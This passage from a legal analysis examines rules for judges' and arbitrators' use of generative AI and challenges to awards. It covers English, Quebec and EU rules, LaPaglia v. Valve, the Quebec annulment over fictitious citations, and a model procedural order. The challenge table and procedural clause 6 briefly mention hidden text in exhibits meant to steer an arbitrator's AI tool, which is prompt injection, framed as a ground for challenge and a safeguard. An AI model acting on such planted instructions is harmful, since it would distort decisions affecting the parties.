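| Search | Discouraged for finding unfamiliar law | Allowed within a specific document, not on the open web | High-risk if the software picks law to fit the facts |
| Summary | Potentially useful if the judge checks it | Allowed if purely descriptive | High-risk if the software picks out what matters |
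| Recommendation | Discouraged | Discouraged | High-risk |
| Drafting reasons | Unclear | Discouraged | High-risk |
| Decision | Not allowed | Not allowed | The law's preamble reserves the final decision for people |

### England and Wales

Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2025 guidance, judges are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". The guidance also covers clerks and judicial assistants, and judges should discuss AI use with their staff. The tasks it lists as potentially useful include summarising text, preparing talks, sorting emails and writing memos.

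The guidance discourages judges from using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That reason is weaker now, since GPT-5 applied the law correctly in every run of the car-accident experiment. A year later, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gave a reason that will still hold as models improve. It commits the courts to using AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". According to Scottish Legal News, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.

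Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the statement on 9 October 2026. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges may use only approved tools, which must store data in the UK, protect it to business standards and have no web access. A steering group chaired by the lead AI judge assesses each new product or use before it can go ahead.

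Approved tools let judges work with private documents. Under the guidance, judges must treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the world, so the café's bank statements could not go into one. But in *Courts*, the justice minister Sackman (2025) says judges also have a secure version of Microsoft Copilot. The ban on web access makes such a tool less useful for research, because it cannot look up a recent case unless someone connects it to a legal library, as JudgeGPT's builders did in Pakistan.

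The position statement requires the judge to review, verify and approve "every AI output used in judicial work". This is demanding for summaries, because checking for omissions means reading the documents, which the guidance requires anyway. A judge who follows both rules can use a summary to navigate a file, but not to avoid reading it. Rose reports that the courts' pilots tested how much human checking the tools need, which is the right thing to measure before judges rely on them.

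There is little risk of a judge anchoring on an AI draft if the judge has already written the reasons. In Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), Birss describes uploading each finished judgment to the courts' secure chatbot to check for inconsistencies and unclear passages. The chatbot is not always right, but he can reject a bad suggestion. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) describes a similar order of work for anonymising judgments, mainly in family cases. The judge writes the judgment in the normal way, and the AI then suggests changes that would hide people's identities.

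### Quebec's narrower list

Quebec's courts published joint guidelines on 4 September 2026, six months after the press reported a ruling that cited nonexistent cases. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* advise judges not to use generative AI to reason about the law, characterise facts, weigh evidence, choose an outcome or write any of the analysis in a decision. The courts' announcement, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, 2026), calls the guidelines recommendations, although parts read like prohibitions.

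Judges may consider AI for five kinds of task:

- correcting, rephrasing or translating text they have written themselves
- administrative work unrelated to judicial reasoning
- building a chronology from facts they have already identified
- writing a purely descriptive summary
- finding information in a specific document

The Canadian Press also reports that judges should not give draft judgments to an AI tool at all, even to correct the text. A Quebec judge who followed the guidelines therefore could not do as Birss does and have AI check a judgment before issuing it.

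For summaries, the guidelines allow AI to help report what someone said, but not to help select what is relevant, decisive or credible. In the café's case, AI could list what each witness said about the tiles, in order, but not pick out the testimony that matters most.

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, criticises the guidelines in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026). Shniger agrees that judges should not delegate decisions, but thinks good guidance should also explain how to use a tool well. Shniger thinks the Quebec document leaves judges to abstain whenever they are unsure, or to conclude that they cannot use AI at all, and that it prevents them from using AI to point out inconsistencies, which AI does well.

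The guidelines do list permitted tasks, so the complaint that they contain only prohibitions is a little unfair. They also include an optional checklist that judges can use to check whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. But Shniger is right that the line between describing and selecting is hard to apply. Software that condenses two hours of testimony into a page has to leave most of it out, which means treating some of it as less important. The line is easier to apply to a complete list of payments or emails.

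The confidentiality rules also prohibit much of what the list allows. Judges should not give an AI tool their notes on a current case or any information that the law protects, and according to the checklist, very little material connected with a pending decision falls outside these categories. For example, a judge may ask for a chronology of facts they have already identified, but a list of those facts would usually count as notes on the case.

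The guidelines are cautious partly because none of the courts has yet deployed a secure, approved tool, and they allow for revision if that changes. They also give a permanent reason, which is that Quebec's four chief judges consider judging a deeply human act that generative AI cannot perform "even in part". The judges argue that AI has no conscience, cannot understand the human context of a case and is not accountable to anyone. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, also thinks AI should never displace human judging, but Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports that he considers it valuable for summarising material in complex cases.

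Adjudicators sometimes discover that a first impression is wrong only when they try to write reasons for it, and a strict rule against AI-written reasons preserves this check. A busy judge would also find such a rule easier to follow than one that allows AI drafting but requires thorough review. Neither argument justifies stopping a judge from using a secure tool to correct the grammar of a finished judgment, because the judge has already done the writing.

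A strict rule also has to reach the court staff who use AI. Quebec's guidelines are for judges, but staff had used AI to prepare both of the orders that American federal judges withdrew in 2025. One of those judges had banned its use in the office. Canadian Lawyer surveyed Canadian courts and found only three with rules on how law clerks may use generative AI.

The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, bans AI from making decisions but permits a longer list of other tasks. According to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria*, judges and staff may use approved tools to organise and find case materials, write summaries and chronologies, help with legal research and proofread. Judges must still read or listen to the evidence. This seems a better balance than Quebec's, provided the approved tools are secure and judges have time to read the evidence.

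### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies an AI system mainly by the purpose its supplier intends for it. One high-risk category covers systems meant to help courts work out what the facts and the law are, and apply that law to the case. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that helps with either task is covered, even if it never recommends a decision. The Commission published the draft for comment in May, so details may change.

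The table pairs some of the Commission's examples.

| Usually not high-risk | High-risk, or likely to be |
|---|---|
| Searching case law by keyword or area of law | Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of a case |
| Transcribing a hearing | Picking out the key arguments from the transcript |
| Sorting new claims by type | Recommending whether a claim is admissible |
| Anonymising a judgment | Drafting a judgment's reasoning |

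Most of the tasks on the left are ancillary, meaning they support the court's work without affecting how a judge decides a case. Others involve the facts or the law, but the Act exempts a system that only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment, or improves work a person has already completed. A tool like Birss's, which checks finished judgments for inconsistencies, might qualify for the last exemption. A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission assesses the parts together.

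A supplier also cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by requiring a person to review the output. The debt-claim checker in Los Angeles would probably be high-risk in Europe because it recommends whether a file meets legal requirements, even though an attorney makes the final check. JudgeGPT would also be high-risk, since it helps judges interpret the law and draft judgments.

The Commission's line has a weakness similar to Quebec's. A timeline that left out the café owner's phone call about the cracked tiles could influence the judge as much as a bad recommendation, yet the Commission treats software that builds a timeline from the evidence as merely organising the material. It accepts that transcription errors can also affect the result, but still does not class transcription as high-risk.

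Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Courts that use such a system must give this job to people with suitable training and authority. These conditions are sensible, but the Act does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A court could formally comply even if its reviewer found only one error in five. Courts could check whether the oversight works by planting test errors in drafts.

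The same category covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court). The Act's preamble limits this to procedures whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. A binding award has such effects, so a European version of the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator would very probably be high-risk. The category does not cover AI that the parties' own lawyers use.

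None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. If a court counts as a public authority, it could install a drafting tool in October 2027 and use it unchanged for almost three years before these duties applied.

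### "Draft reasons for the outcome I have chosen"

Suppose the judge in the café's case has heard both sides and decided on £6,500, the £8,000 invoice less £1,500 for badly laid tiles. The judge then gives an AI tool the file and asks it to draft reasons for that outcome. This leaves the tool to work out why the café's account of the tiles was more convincing than the builder's.

In England, neither the guidance nor the main reports of the position statement deal with this request directly. The judge has chosen the outcome, as the statement requires. But if the tool explains why the café should be believed, it has arguably replaced the judge's reasoning, which the statement forbids. According to Law360, Birss hinted that having AI write rulings from scratch would go too far. A cautious English judge would therefore not send the request. A judge who did send it would have to use an approved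 tool and verify every line.

Quebec's guidelines advise against using AI to formulate the reasons for a decision, even if the judge chose the outcome. AI could at most help with the descriptive background, such as what each side claimed, and the judge would have to check and rework that text. The confidentiality rules would probably still prevent the judge from entering the case file into the tool.

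Digital Watch does not list drafting reasons among the supportive tasks for AI in Victoria's courts, and judges there must exercise their own judgment in giving reasons. They would be allowed to use AI to proofread the finished text.

The EU's AI Act does not forbid judges from asking AI to draft a judgment, but a tool made for that purpose would be high-risk. The Commission's draft specifically mentions software that drafts "the reasoning part" of a judgment. It also includes software that drafts decisions in small claims or payment orders for undisputed debts, so a tool is not exempt just because it handles low-value or easy cases. A judge's private use of a general chatbot might fall outside these rules, because the supplier did not intend it for judging. If a court officially adopted the chatbot for drafting judgments, however, the court could take on the supplier's duties under the Act.

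American federal judges have more freedom. The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. This may not rule out using AI to draft a decision the judge has already made, as Rodriguez, the Texas judge, sometimes does in areas of law he knows well. LegalTech Monitor's *ABA Working Group Publishes Guidelines for Responsible AI Use* (2025) describes guidelines he wrote with four other judges and a research professor. These guidelines, which are not official federal policy, leave final responsibility for decisions with judges. EDRM's *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* quotes the guidelines' warning that relying too much on AI undermines human judgment.

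New York State's Unified Court System has an AI policy that covers all its judges and staff, including when they do court work on their own devices (UCS, 2025). Its chief administrative judge says AI is not designed to replace human judgment or discretion, but this principle does not make clear whether a judge may ask AI for a draft.

The request would be much easier to defend if the judge already had reasons and asked the tool only to word them. The judge could write, "I believed the café because its photographs show uneven adhesive, and the builder's warning about thin tiles does not explain that. Put this into clear prose." Quebec would still advise against this, but the English rules do not seem to rule it out if the tool is approved. Courts that want to allow some AI drafting could require judges to write down their findings and the evidence for them before opening the tool.

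### Whether judges must disclose their use of AI

English judges generally do not have to disclose that they used AI, because the guidance treats it like other research or preparatory work, which judges have never had to describe. Witnesses may soon face a stricter rule. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, wants people to declare any AI they used to prepare witness statements or expert reports. The builder might then have to declare that AI helped to write his statement, while the judge could use AI to summarise it without disclosing it.

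It makes sense to treat witness statements differently from judgments because a witness statement is evidence, and its value depends on its being the witness's own account. A judgment sets out its reasons, so the parties can test them without knowing how the judge prepared. But they can't test what the judgment leaves out. If an AI summary left out the builder's warning about the tiles, the judgment may never mention the warning, and the builder will not know why.

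Quebec's guidelines do not require disclosure either, though the optional checklist includes the question of whether the use of AI could be disclosed without harming public confidence. The American interim guidance suggests that judges consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring courts to disclose their use of AI. A court that uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about individuals will have to inform those individuals. This duty also starts in December 2027. It does not cover companies, but the Commission counts sole traders as individuals, so a builder who trades alone might be entitled to notice even though the company that owns the café is not.

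A disclosure rule would work better if it covered only uses of AI that could have affected the result, such as a summary of disputed evidence or a draft of the reasons. If judges had to disclose every use of AI, each judgment would end with a standard sentence that nobody would read. Keeping the prompts and outputs would also help if an appeal court could inspect them when a party raised a serious doubt. Judges would reasonably object that this exposes their private deliberations, so the appeal court might look at the record first and release only what the parties need.

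### Appeals and discipline

An English judgment is not invalid just because the judge used AI against official guidance. An appeal court will overturn a decision that was wrong, or one that was unjust because of a serious procedural irregularity. The café would therefore have to show, for instance, that the judge relied on a nonexistent case or ignored its photographs. Even then, the appeal court could uphold the judgment if the result was right for other reasons.

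The café would have a stronger argument if the judge had asked a chatbot for outside facts, such as how long thin floor tiles usually last, and relied on the answer without telling either side. Neither the builder nor the café could have challenged that answer. Quebec's guidelines specifically advise against this practice, and it would be unfair even if the chatbot was right.

Under Quebec's guidelines, judges are responsible for every fact, quotation and citation and cannot blame any error on the AI tool, but the guidelines set no penalty. The two American judges who withdrew faulty orders described corrected rulings and tighter office procedures in their letters, but no disciplinary measures.

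Discipline is usually separate from appeal. England's Judicial Conduct Investigations Office deals with judges' personal conduct and does not review their decisions. The complaints procedure for American federal judges also excludes complaints directly about the merits of a ruling. A judge who misses one invented citation will therefore probably face a correction and embarrassment. Lying about using AI, or repeatedly ignoring the rules after a warning, would look much more like misconduct. Putting confidential documents into a public chatbot could also have consequences. English judges who do so by accident must report it to their leadership judge and the Judicial Office.

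The EU's AI Act adds penalties, which can include fines and warnings, for suppliers and users of AI systems who break its rules. It does not give a losing party a new way to overturn a judgment. If a court used a drafting tool that broke the Act, the party would still have to bring an ordinary appeal and show what was wrong with the decision.

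## The arbitrator's duty to decide, and challenges to awards

A party that loses an arbitration usually cannot appeal, even if the arbitrator misread the contract. But it can ask a court to set the award aside if the arbitrator did not really make the decision. The appointment is personal because parties choose an arbitrator, or an institution to appoint one, to get a particular person's judgment. In England, an arbitrator's authority ends at death and does not pass to a colleague. In France, only a natural person can act as an arbitrator, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

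The Quebec court that set aside an award full of invented authorities connected this duty to the right to a hearing. Barry Sookman (2026) reports that it relied on the maxim "he who decides must hear". Suppose the café's owner explains the cracked tiles to an arbitrator, who then simply uses the figure that software produces. The owner was heard by someone who did not decide the case.

### Lessons from tribunal secretaries

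Arbitrators are allowed help, and in large cases they often have a secretary, usually a younger lawyer, who organises documents, summarises submissions and sometimes drafts parts of the award. Long before language models existed, parties were arguing about how much a secretary may do.

The best-known dispute concerns the Yukos awards of 2014, in which a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside, partly because the tribunal's assistant had billed about 3,000 hours, more than any of the three arbitrators. A linguist hired by Russia concluded that the assistant had probably written most of the main sections. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2020, reasoning that even if the assistant had drafted much of the text, the arbitrators could adopt it as their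 own.

In *P v Q*, a 2017 English case, the chair of a tribunal accidentally sent one side's lawyers an email meant for the tribunal's secretary, in which the chair asked for the secretary's reaction to that side's latest letter. That side then asked the High Court to remove the other two arbitrators, arguing that they had left too much to the chair and the secretary. The judge refused. He thought it safer not to ask a secretary for views on the merits, but held that an arbitrator who hears such a view can still exercise independent judgment.

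Both courts cared more about who exercised judgment than about who drafted the text. On this approach, a secretary may summarise the builder's evidence and draft the account of each side's claims, but the arbitrator must decide whether the builder laid the tiles badly.

Much of this carries over to AI. Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026) suggests that the difficult cases arise when an arbitrator wants the software's view on an issue the tribunal must decide. Under *P v Q*, an arbitrator would not be delegating the decision merely by asking a model whether the builder's offer to "sort the floor" was an admission. But the judge assumed that an arbitrator can hear a view and remain independent. In the Spanish experiment on criminal cases, many people who had first judged correctly changed their answer after seeing wrong AI advice.

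A model differs from a secretary in other ways too. Parties usually know who the secretary is and can object to a conflict of interest, but they may not know that the arbitrator uses a model, or which one. A secretary who can't find a precedent will normally say so, while a model may invent one. Russia's argument also began with the hours the assistant billed, but a model can draft an award in minutes and bills no hours. But a log can preserve every request to a model and every answer, and nobody has such a record of an arbitrator's conversations with a secretary.

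### The grounds for a challenge

In the United States, section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act lists the grounds on which a court may vacate an award. The list is closed, so parties cannot add to it by contract.

| Ground in section 10 | What the losing party must prove about AI | Why that is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption, fraud or undue means | The other side dishonestly steered the arbitrator's tool, for example with hidden text in an exhibit, and this affected the award | The party rarely knows which tool read the exhibit or what it answered |
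| Evident partiality or corruption | The arbitrator favoured one side or hid a tie to it, such as shares in a party that makes the tool | A model's own leaning may not count, and proving it takes many runs on the same version |
| Refusal to hear evidence, or other misbehaviour that harmed a party | The arbitrator ignored important evidence, for example because an AI summary left it out | An award need not discuss every document, so its silence proves little |
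| Exceeding powers | AI made a decision that the contract gave to the arbitrator | Usually only the arbitrator knows whether the conclusion or the AI draft came first |

The New York Convention applies when the winner tries to collect in another country. The more than 170 countries that have joined this treaty normally enforce each other's awards, but Article V lets their courts refuse on a few grounds. A refusal blocks enforcement only in that country, while setting an award aside cancels it at the arbitration's legal home, or seat.

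| Ground in Article V | What the losing party must prove about AI | Why that is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacity or an invalid agreement | The party could not validly agree to the AI process, or the governing law makes that agreement invalid | A signed contract that describes the process is strong evidence of consent |
| No proper notice or no chance to present its case | The award relies on facts or law from AI that the party could not answer | The party has to show that the point came from outside the file |
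| A decision beyond the dispute submitted | AI introduced a claim that nobody had made, and the arbitrator ruled on it | The court may see the new point as part of the reasoning on an existing claim |
| A tribunal or procedure the parties did not agree to | The parties had agreed on a human decision or limits on AI, and the arbitrator broke that agreement | Most contracts do not mention AI, and arbitrators use it in private |
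| An award that is not yet binding, or that a court at the seat has set aside or suspended | Nothing more about AI, once the party has the court's order | The party must first win at the seat, with the same problems of proof |
| A type of dispute that arbitrators may not decide | Nothing about AI, because this depends on the type of dispute | AI evidence cannot help |
| Conflict with public policy | Enforcing the award would violate the country's basic principles of justice | Courts interpret this narrowly, and the result may be defensible even if the process was poor |

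Maurer (2026), in *AI = Arbitrators' Intelligence*, warns that a court could refuse to enforce an award if the arbitrator used AI for "decision relevant tasks" without every party's explicit consent. This is sensible advice to arbitrators, but probably too broad as a prediction of what courts will do, because arbitrators have never needed consent to search a legal database, and a search can affect a decision.

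Hallucinations in an award give the losing party evidence to cite in a challenge. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without such errors. An arbitrator who signed an accurate, fluent draft without reading it would leave almost no evidence of this in the award.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia, who buys computer games on Valve's online platform Steam, claimed that Valve had broken competition law and overcharged him by about $3,267. An American Arbitration Association arbitrator heard his case together with 22 others and rejected all his claims in January 2025. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to vacate the award, arguing that the arbitrator had combined the cases without his consent, refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and "outsourced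 his adjudicative role" to AI.

The evidence of AI use was circumstantial. The hearing had taken ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript, but the 29-page award came only 15 days after the last brief, over Christmas and just before the arbitrator's trip to the Galápagos. During a break, the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article about an aviation club. The award also included statements that, according to LaPaglia, nobody had made in the arbitration, such as the claim that the games platform Roblox had done well with "horror elements". A law clerk for LaPaglia's lawyer gave ChatGPT the Roblox passage and got the reply that the style suggested AI.

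None of this shows who decided the case. An arbitrator who had sat through the hearing could write 29 pages in two weeks. LaPaglia called the Roblox claim false because Roblox is for children, but users have made popular horror games there, and the arbitrator may have known about them. Using facts from outside the record would still be unfair, but it would not prove that the arbitrator delegated the decision. ChatGPT's answer about who wrote a paragraph is very weak evidence. In a reply quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), Valve also pointed out that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer for AI-fabricated citations.

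In its latest ruling in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the case on 9 December for lack of jurisdiction, without reaching the AI argument. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction. The challenge must raise a separate issue of federal law, or the parties must come from different states and have more than $75,000 at stake. LaPaglia's award was for zero dollars, and the court could not base jurisdiction on the original dispute. He argued that his legal fees would exceed the threshold if he won a new hearing, but the court refused to count them. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June.

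This matters for the small disputes where AI drafting is most attractive. If the American builder with the $60,000 invoice wanted to challenge an award, a federal court would normally have to turn the case away. The builder would have to go to a state court, whose ruling might do little to settle the law elsewhere.

### The Quebec award and the law elsewhere

All five authorities cited in the award were invented, which gave the Quebec challengers the evidence that LaPaglia lacked. Mayer Brown calls the April 2026 ruling the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The court concluded on the balance of probabilities that the arbitrator had improperly delegated the decision, and did not require expert evidence of AI use. It compared AI to a law clerk, who may help with research while the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning.

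The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, gave a different account to Global Arbitration Review, a trade publication. He said he had drafted the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, he delegated the search for authorities but not the decision. Ziegler and Cyr (2026), in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities*, say the court found that he had effectively left the drafting of the reasons to a third party.

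In the Yukos case, another person's drafting was not enough to annul the awards, because the arbitrators could read their assistant's text and adopt it. The Quebec award differed because it relied on cases that don't exist, so there was no reasoning in them to adopt. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that the court did not set the award aside merely because AI was used. The court would also let an award stand if AI use was minor.

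In its ruling, the Quebec Superior Court acknowledged that it could not correct a decision merely because it was "surprising, or even legally tenuous". Oddly, this leaves an arbitrator who cites five fake cases more exposed to a challenge than one who reaches the same result by misreading five real ones. The distinction makes some sense, because the fake cases prove that nobody checked the reasons. But an award made with careless use of AI will usually survive a challenge if its citations happen to be real.

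An English court would ask whether the irregularity caused substantial injustice. Suppose an arbitrator cites a fake case against the café without warning. Mayer Brown thinks this could breach the duty of fairness, but the café would still have to show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently without the fake case. If the contract clearly settled the point, the challenge could fail. A party can also lose the right to object if it stays silent about a problem it could have found with reasonable diligence. The café should therefore check the cases the builder's lawyer cites during the arbitration, though it cannot do this for a case that first appears in the award.

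Under French law, a party could argue more directly that the arbitrator had failed to carry out the mandate because AI had effectively decided the case. For Germany, Gleiss Lutz points to the rule on defective arbitral procedure, which resembles the ground that succeeded in Quebec. A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration* counts the Quebec and California rulings among the first decided cases on AI in arbitration. It also mentions a Dubai case, which involved AI errors in a witness statement rather than an award.

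### Awards with no human arbitrator

American lawyers disagree about whether parties could have AI decide a dispute without a human arbitrator. *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026) argues that courts cannot enforce an AI-only award under the Federal Arbitration Act. When Congress passed the Act in 1925, an "arbitrator" meant a person, and Evans thinks courts must apply that meaning until Congress changes it. He adds that section 10 covers partiality and corruption, concepts that make little sense for software.

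Evans accepts that parties may agree to follow an AI's answer, just as they may agree to toss a coin, but says the result would be a valid contract, not an award. If the builder had an award, it could ask a court for quick confirmation, and the café would have only a few grounds for objecting. To enforce a contract, the builder would have to sue for breach, and the café could raise the usual contract defences.

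Broyde and Mei (2024) take the opposite view in *Don't Kill the Baby!*. They argue that the Act allows parties to agree on an AI arbitrator, and that arbitration is a good place to try the technology because the parties can define their own standards of fairness. They would set aside the debate about whether AI is a person and compare AI arbitration with human arbitration in practice. Imre Szalai, whom Evans quotes, argues from history that merchants campaigned for the Act because they wanted efficient ways to resolve disputes, so a flexible reading would serve its purpose.

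Evans's reply to Szalai depends partly on a Supreme Court ruling that parties cannot contract for extra grounds of review. He reasons that if they cannot change section 10, they cannot change who counts as an arbitrator. That doesn't follow, because the ruling concerned what courts do after an award, not whom the parties may appoint. A law's words can also cover things its drafters never imagined, so a 1925 law on "vehicles" could apply to a modern electric car.

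Evans's point about section 10 is stronger. A court could still vacate an AI-only award that one party obtained by fraud, but the grounds about arbitrators' conduct would protect the loser much less. A court could stretch "partiality" to cover the company that runs the software, but that would be rewriting the Act. Evans also argues that enforcing such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, partly because parties may not understand the basis for the decision. This argument is less convincing because American courts already enforce unexplained awards by human arbitrators.

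Evans is probably right about what American judges would do today, especially those who interpret statutes by their original wording. Broyde and Mei have the better argument about what Congress could sensibly allow between two willing businesses. Evans himself suggests legislation requiring informed consent, explanations, bias checks and meaningful court review. An award that a human arbitrator reviews and signs, as in the American Arbitration Association's service, avoids his main objection as long as the arbitrator actually decides the case.

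### California's ban on delegation

California has written the arbitrator's duty to decide into statute. The governor signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for such laws. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment.

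Earlier versions of the bill went further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) describes a clause that would have banned arbitrators from giving AI any task that could influence a decision, which could have included a summary or even a search. The legislature dropped that clause and a sentence making arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award. The American Arbitration Association had opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, warning that the bill's safeguards could impede innovation.

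It is unclear whether the association's AI Arbitrator remains lawful in California. Reed Smith concluded in *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) that the bill's January version would have ruled it out. The final text still bans delegating any part of the decision, and the software analyses each issue before the arbitrator does. The association could reply that the software only makes proposals and the arbitrator decides every issue. The new section on arbitrators sets no penalty, so a court will probably clarify its meaning when a losing party asks to have an award vacated.

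The winning party might then argue that federal law pre-empts, or overrides, the California rule. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms and bars states from interfering with them or treating them worse than other contracts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) reasoned that the bill should survive this challenge because it only guides the use of AI and does not affect whether claims go to arbitration. But the Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (2026) reported that the committee's analysis raised questions about this part of the bill.

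The committee's reasoning is persuasive for an arbitrator who secretly uses a chatbot, since the parties never agreed to that. It is less persuasive if the builder and the café chose the AI Arbitrator, because the state would be blocking a procedure in their contract. If Evans is right that an AI-only decision is not arbitration under federal law, the Act would not protect an agreement to use one, and California could ban it. The AI Arbitrator has a human arbitrator, so the association would have a much better claim to federal protection.

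### What arbitral bodies advise

Arbitral bodies agree that arbitrators must make the decision, but differ on what arbitrators should tell the parties. Ciarb's *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) encourages arbitrators to consult the parties about AI. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC) leaves more to the arbitrator in its 2024 guidelines. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the American Arbitration Association requires disclosure.

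| | Ciarb | SVAMC | American Arbitration Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Consult the parties, and avoid a tool if they disagree about it | No general requirement | Both sides must agree to the AI Arbitrator |
| Disclosure | Encouraged | Case by case, but required before relying on AI information from outside the record | Arbitrators tell the parties which tools they use |
| Confidentiality | Check how a tool stores and uses data | Enter confidential material only into vetted, authorised tools | Existing duties of confidentiality still apply |
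| Responsibility | The arbitrator answers for the whole award | The arbitrator may not delegate any part of the decision | The arbitrator exercises independent judgment and checks AI output against trusted sources |

California adopted a rule on outside information that is almost word for word SVAMC's, so voluntary guidance has become law there. Elsewhere, such guidance binds an arbitrator only if the parties, the institution or the arbitrator adopts it. Bloomberg Government reports that JAMS, a competitor of the American Arbitration Association, offers AI transcription but has issued guidance only on disputes about AI systems.

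Ciarb's approach to consent gives each party nearly a veto over the arbitrator's use of AI. That is reasonable for an AI analysis of the evidence, but excessive for a spelling checker. Disclosure is easier to justify, because a party that knows which tool the arbitrator uses can object before the award instead of guessing afterwards.

### A procedural order for the builder's case

Arbitrators can settle these points in a procedural order, which sets the rules for a case. Law360's *Mitigating AI-based challenges in arbitration* (2026) reports that some orders already include AI clauses. An order for the builder and the café in England might read as follows, with the reason after each clause.

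1. *The arbitrator may use the named tool and version to search the file, build a timeline and check the wording of a finished draft.* Any other use needs the parties' agreement. Naming the version matters because an update can change a model's answers.
2. *The arbitrator will read all the evidence, decide every disputed issue and write the reasons before showing any of them to the tool.* A dated draft would then help to prove that the arbitrator decided first.
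3. *The arbitrator will not rely on facts or authorities from outside the file until both sides have had three working days to comment.* If the tool suggests that thin tiles usually crack within a year, the builder gets a chance to reply.
4. *The arbitrator will open and read every authority that the award cites.* The Quebec arbitrator skipped this check.
5. *Nobody will enter case documents into a tool that trains on them or shows them to outsiders.* The clause covers the parties as well, because the builder's lawyer could leak the café's bank statements just as easily as the arbitrator could.
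6. *Each side is responsible for what it files, and no document may contain hidden instructions to software.* If a party breaks this rule, the other side has a strong argument that the award is tainted by fraud.
7. *The arbitrator will keep all requests to the tool and its answers until the time for a challenge has passed, and will release them only if a court orders it.* In England a party normally has 28 days to challenge an award. The clause preserves evidence while keeping the arbitrator's deliberations private.
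8. *A party that learns of a breach must object within seven days.* Otherwise a party could keep quiet, wait for the award and complain only if it lost.

Both sides should sign the order, because Article V protects the procedure that the parties agreed to, and a court abroad might not treat an arbitrator's order as their agreement. If they sign, the café could show that the arbitrator broke clause 4 instead of having to prove that AI "made the decision", which is much harder.

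Clause 2 is stricter than the secretary cases require, but it adds little work here because each side's statements are limited to 5,000 words. In a dispute with thousands of documents, the parties might let AI draft the account of what each side argued, then check it themselves before the arbitrator relies on it.

### Who pays for a failed award

Arbitrators are rarely held liable for their mistakes. English law protects them unless they act in bad faith, and American courts give them an immunity similar to a judge's. This protection exists so that a losing party can't pressure an arbitrator by threatening to sue. Carelessly trusting a fake citation would probably not count as bad faith, but signing an award while knowing that nobody had read the evidence might, though courts have yet to decide this.

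The parties therefore bear most of the loss. In Quebec, the court gave the parties 60 days to appoint a new arbitrator, so the care provider has to argue the case again more than a year after the first hearing. If a court set aside the café's award, the builder and the café might have to pay for a second arbitration as well as the challenge. A second arbitration under Ciarb's scheme would cost each of them another £1,250 plus tax, which is a lot for an £8,000 dispute.

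Suing the company that made the AI tool would also be difficult. The parties usually have no contract with the company, and its terms with the arbitrator will often limit its liability. An institution that supplies its own software would in principle be easier to sue, but the American Arbitration Association's rules exclude the association's liability.

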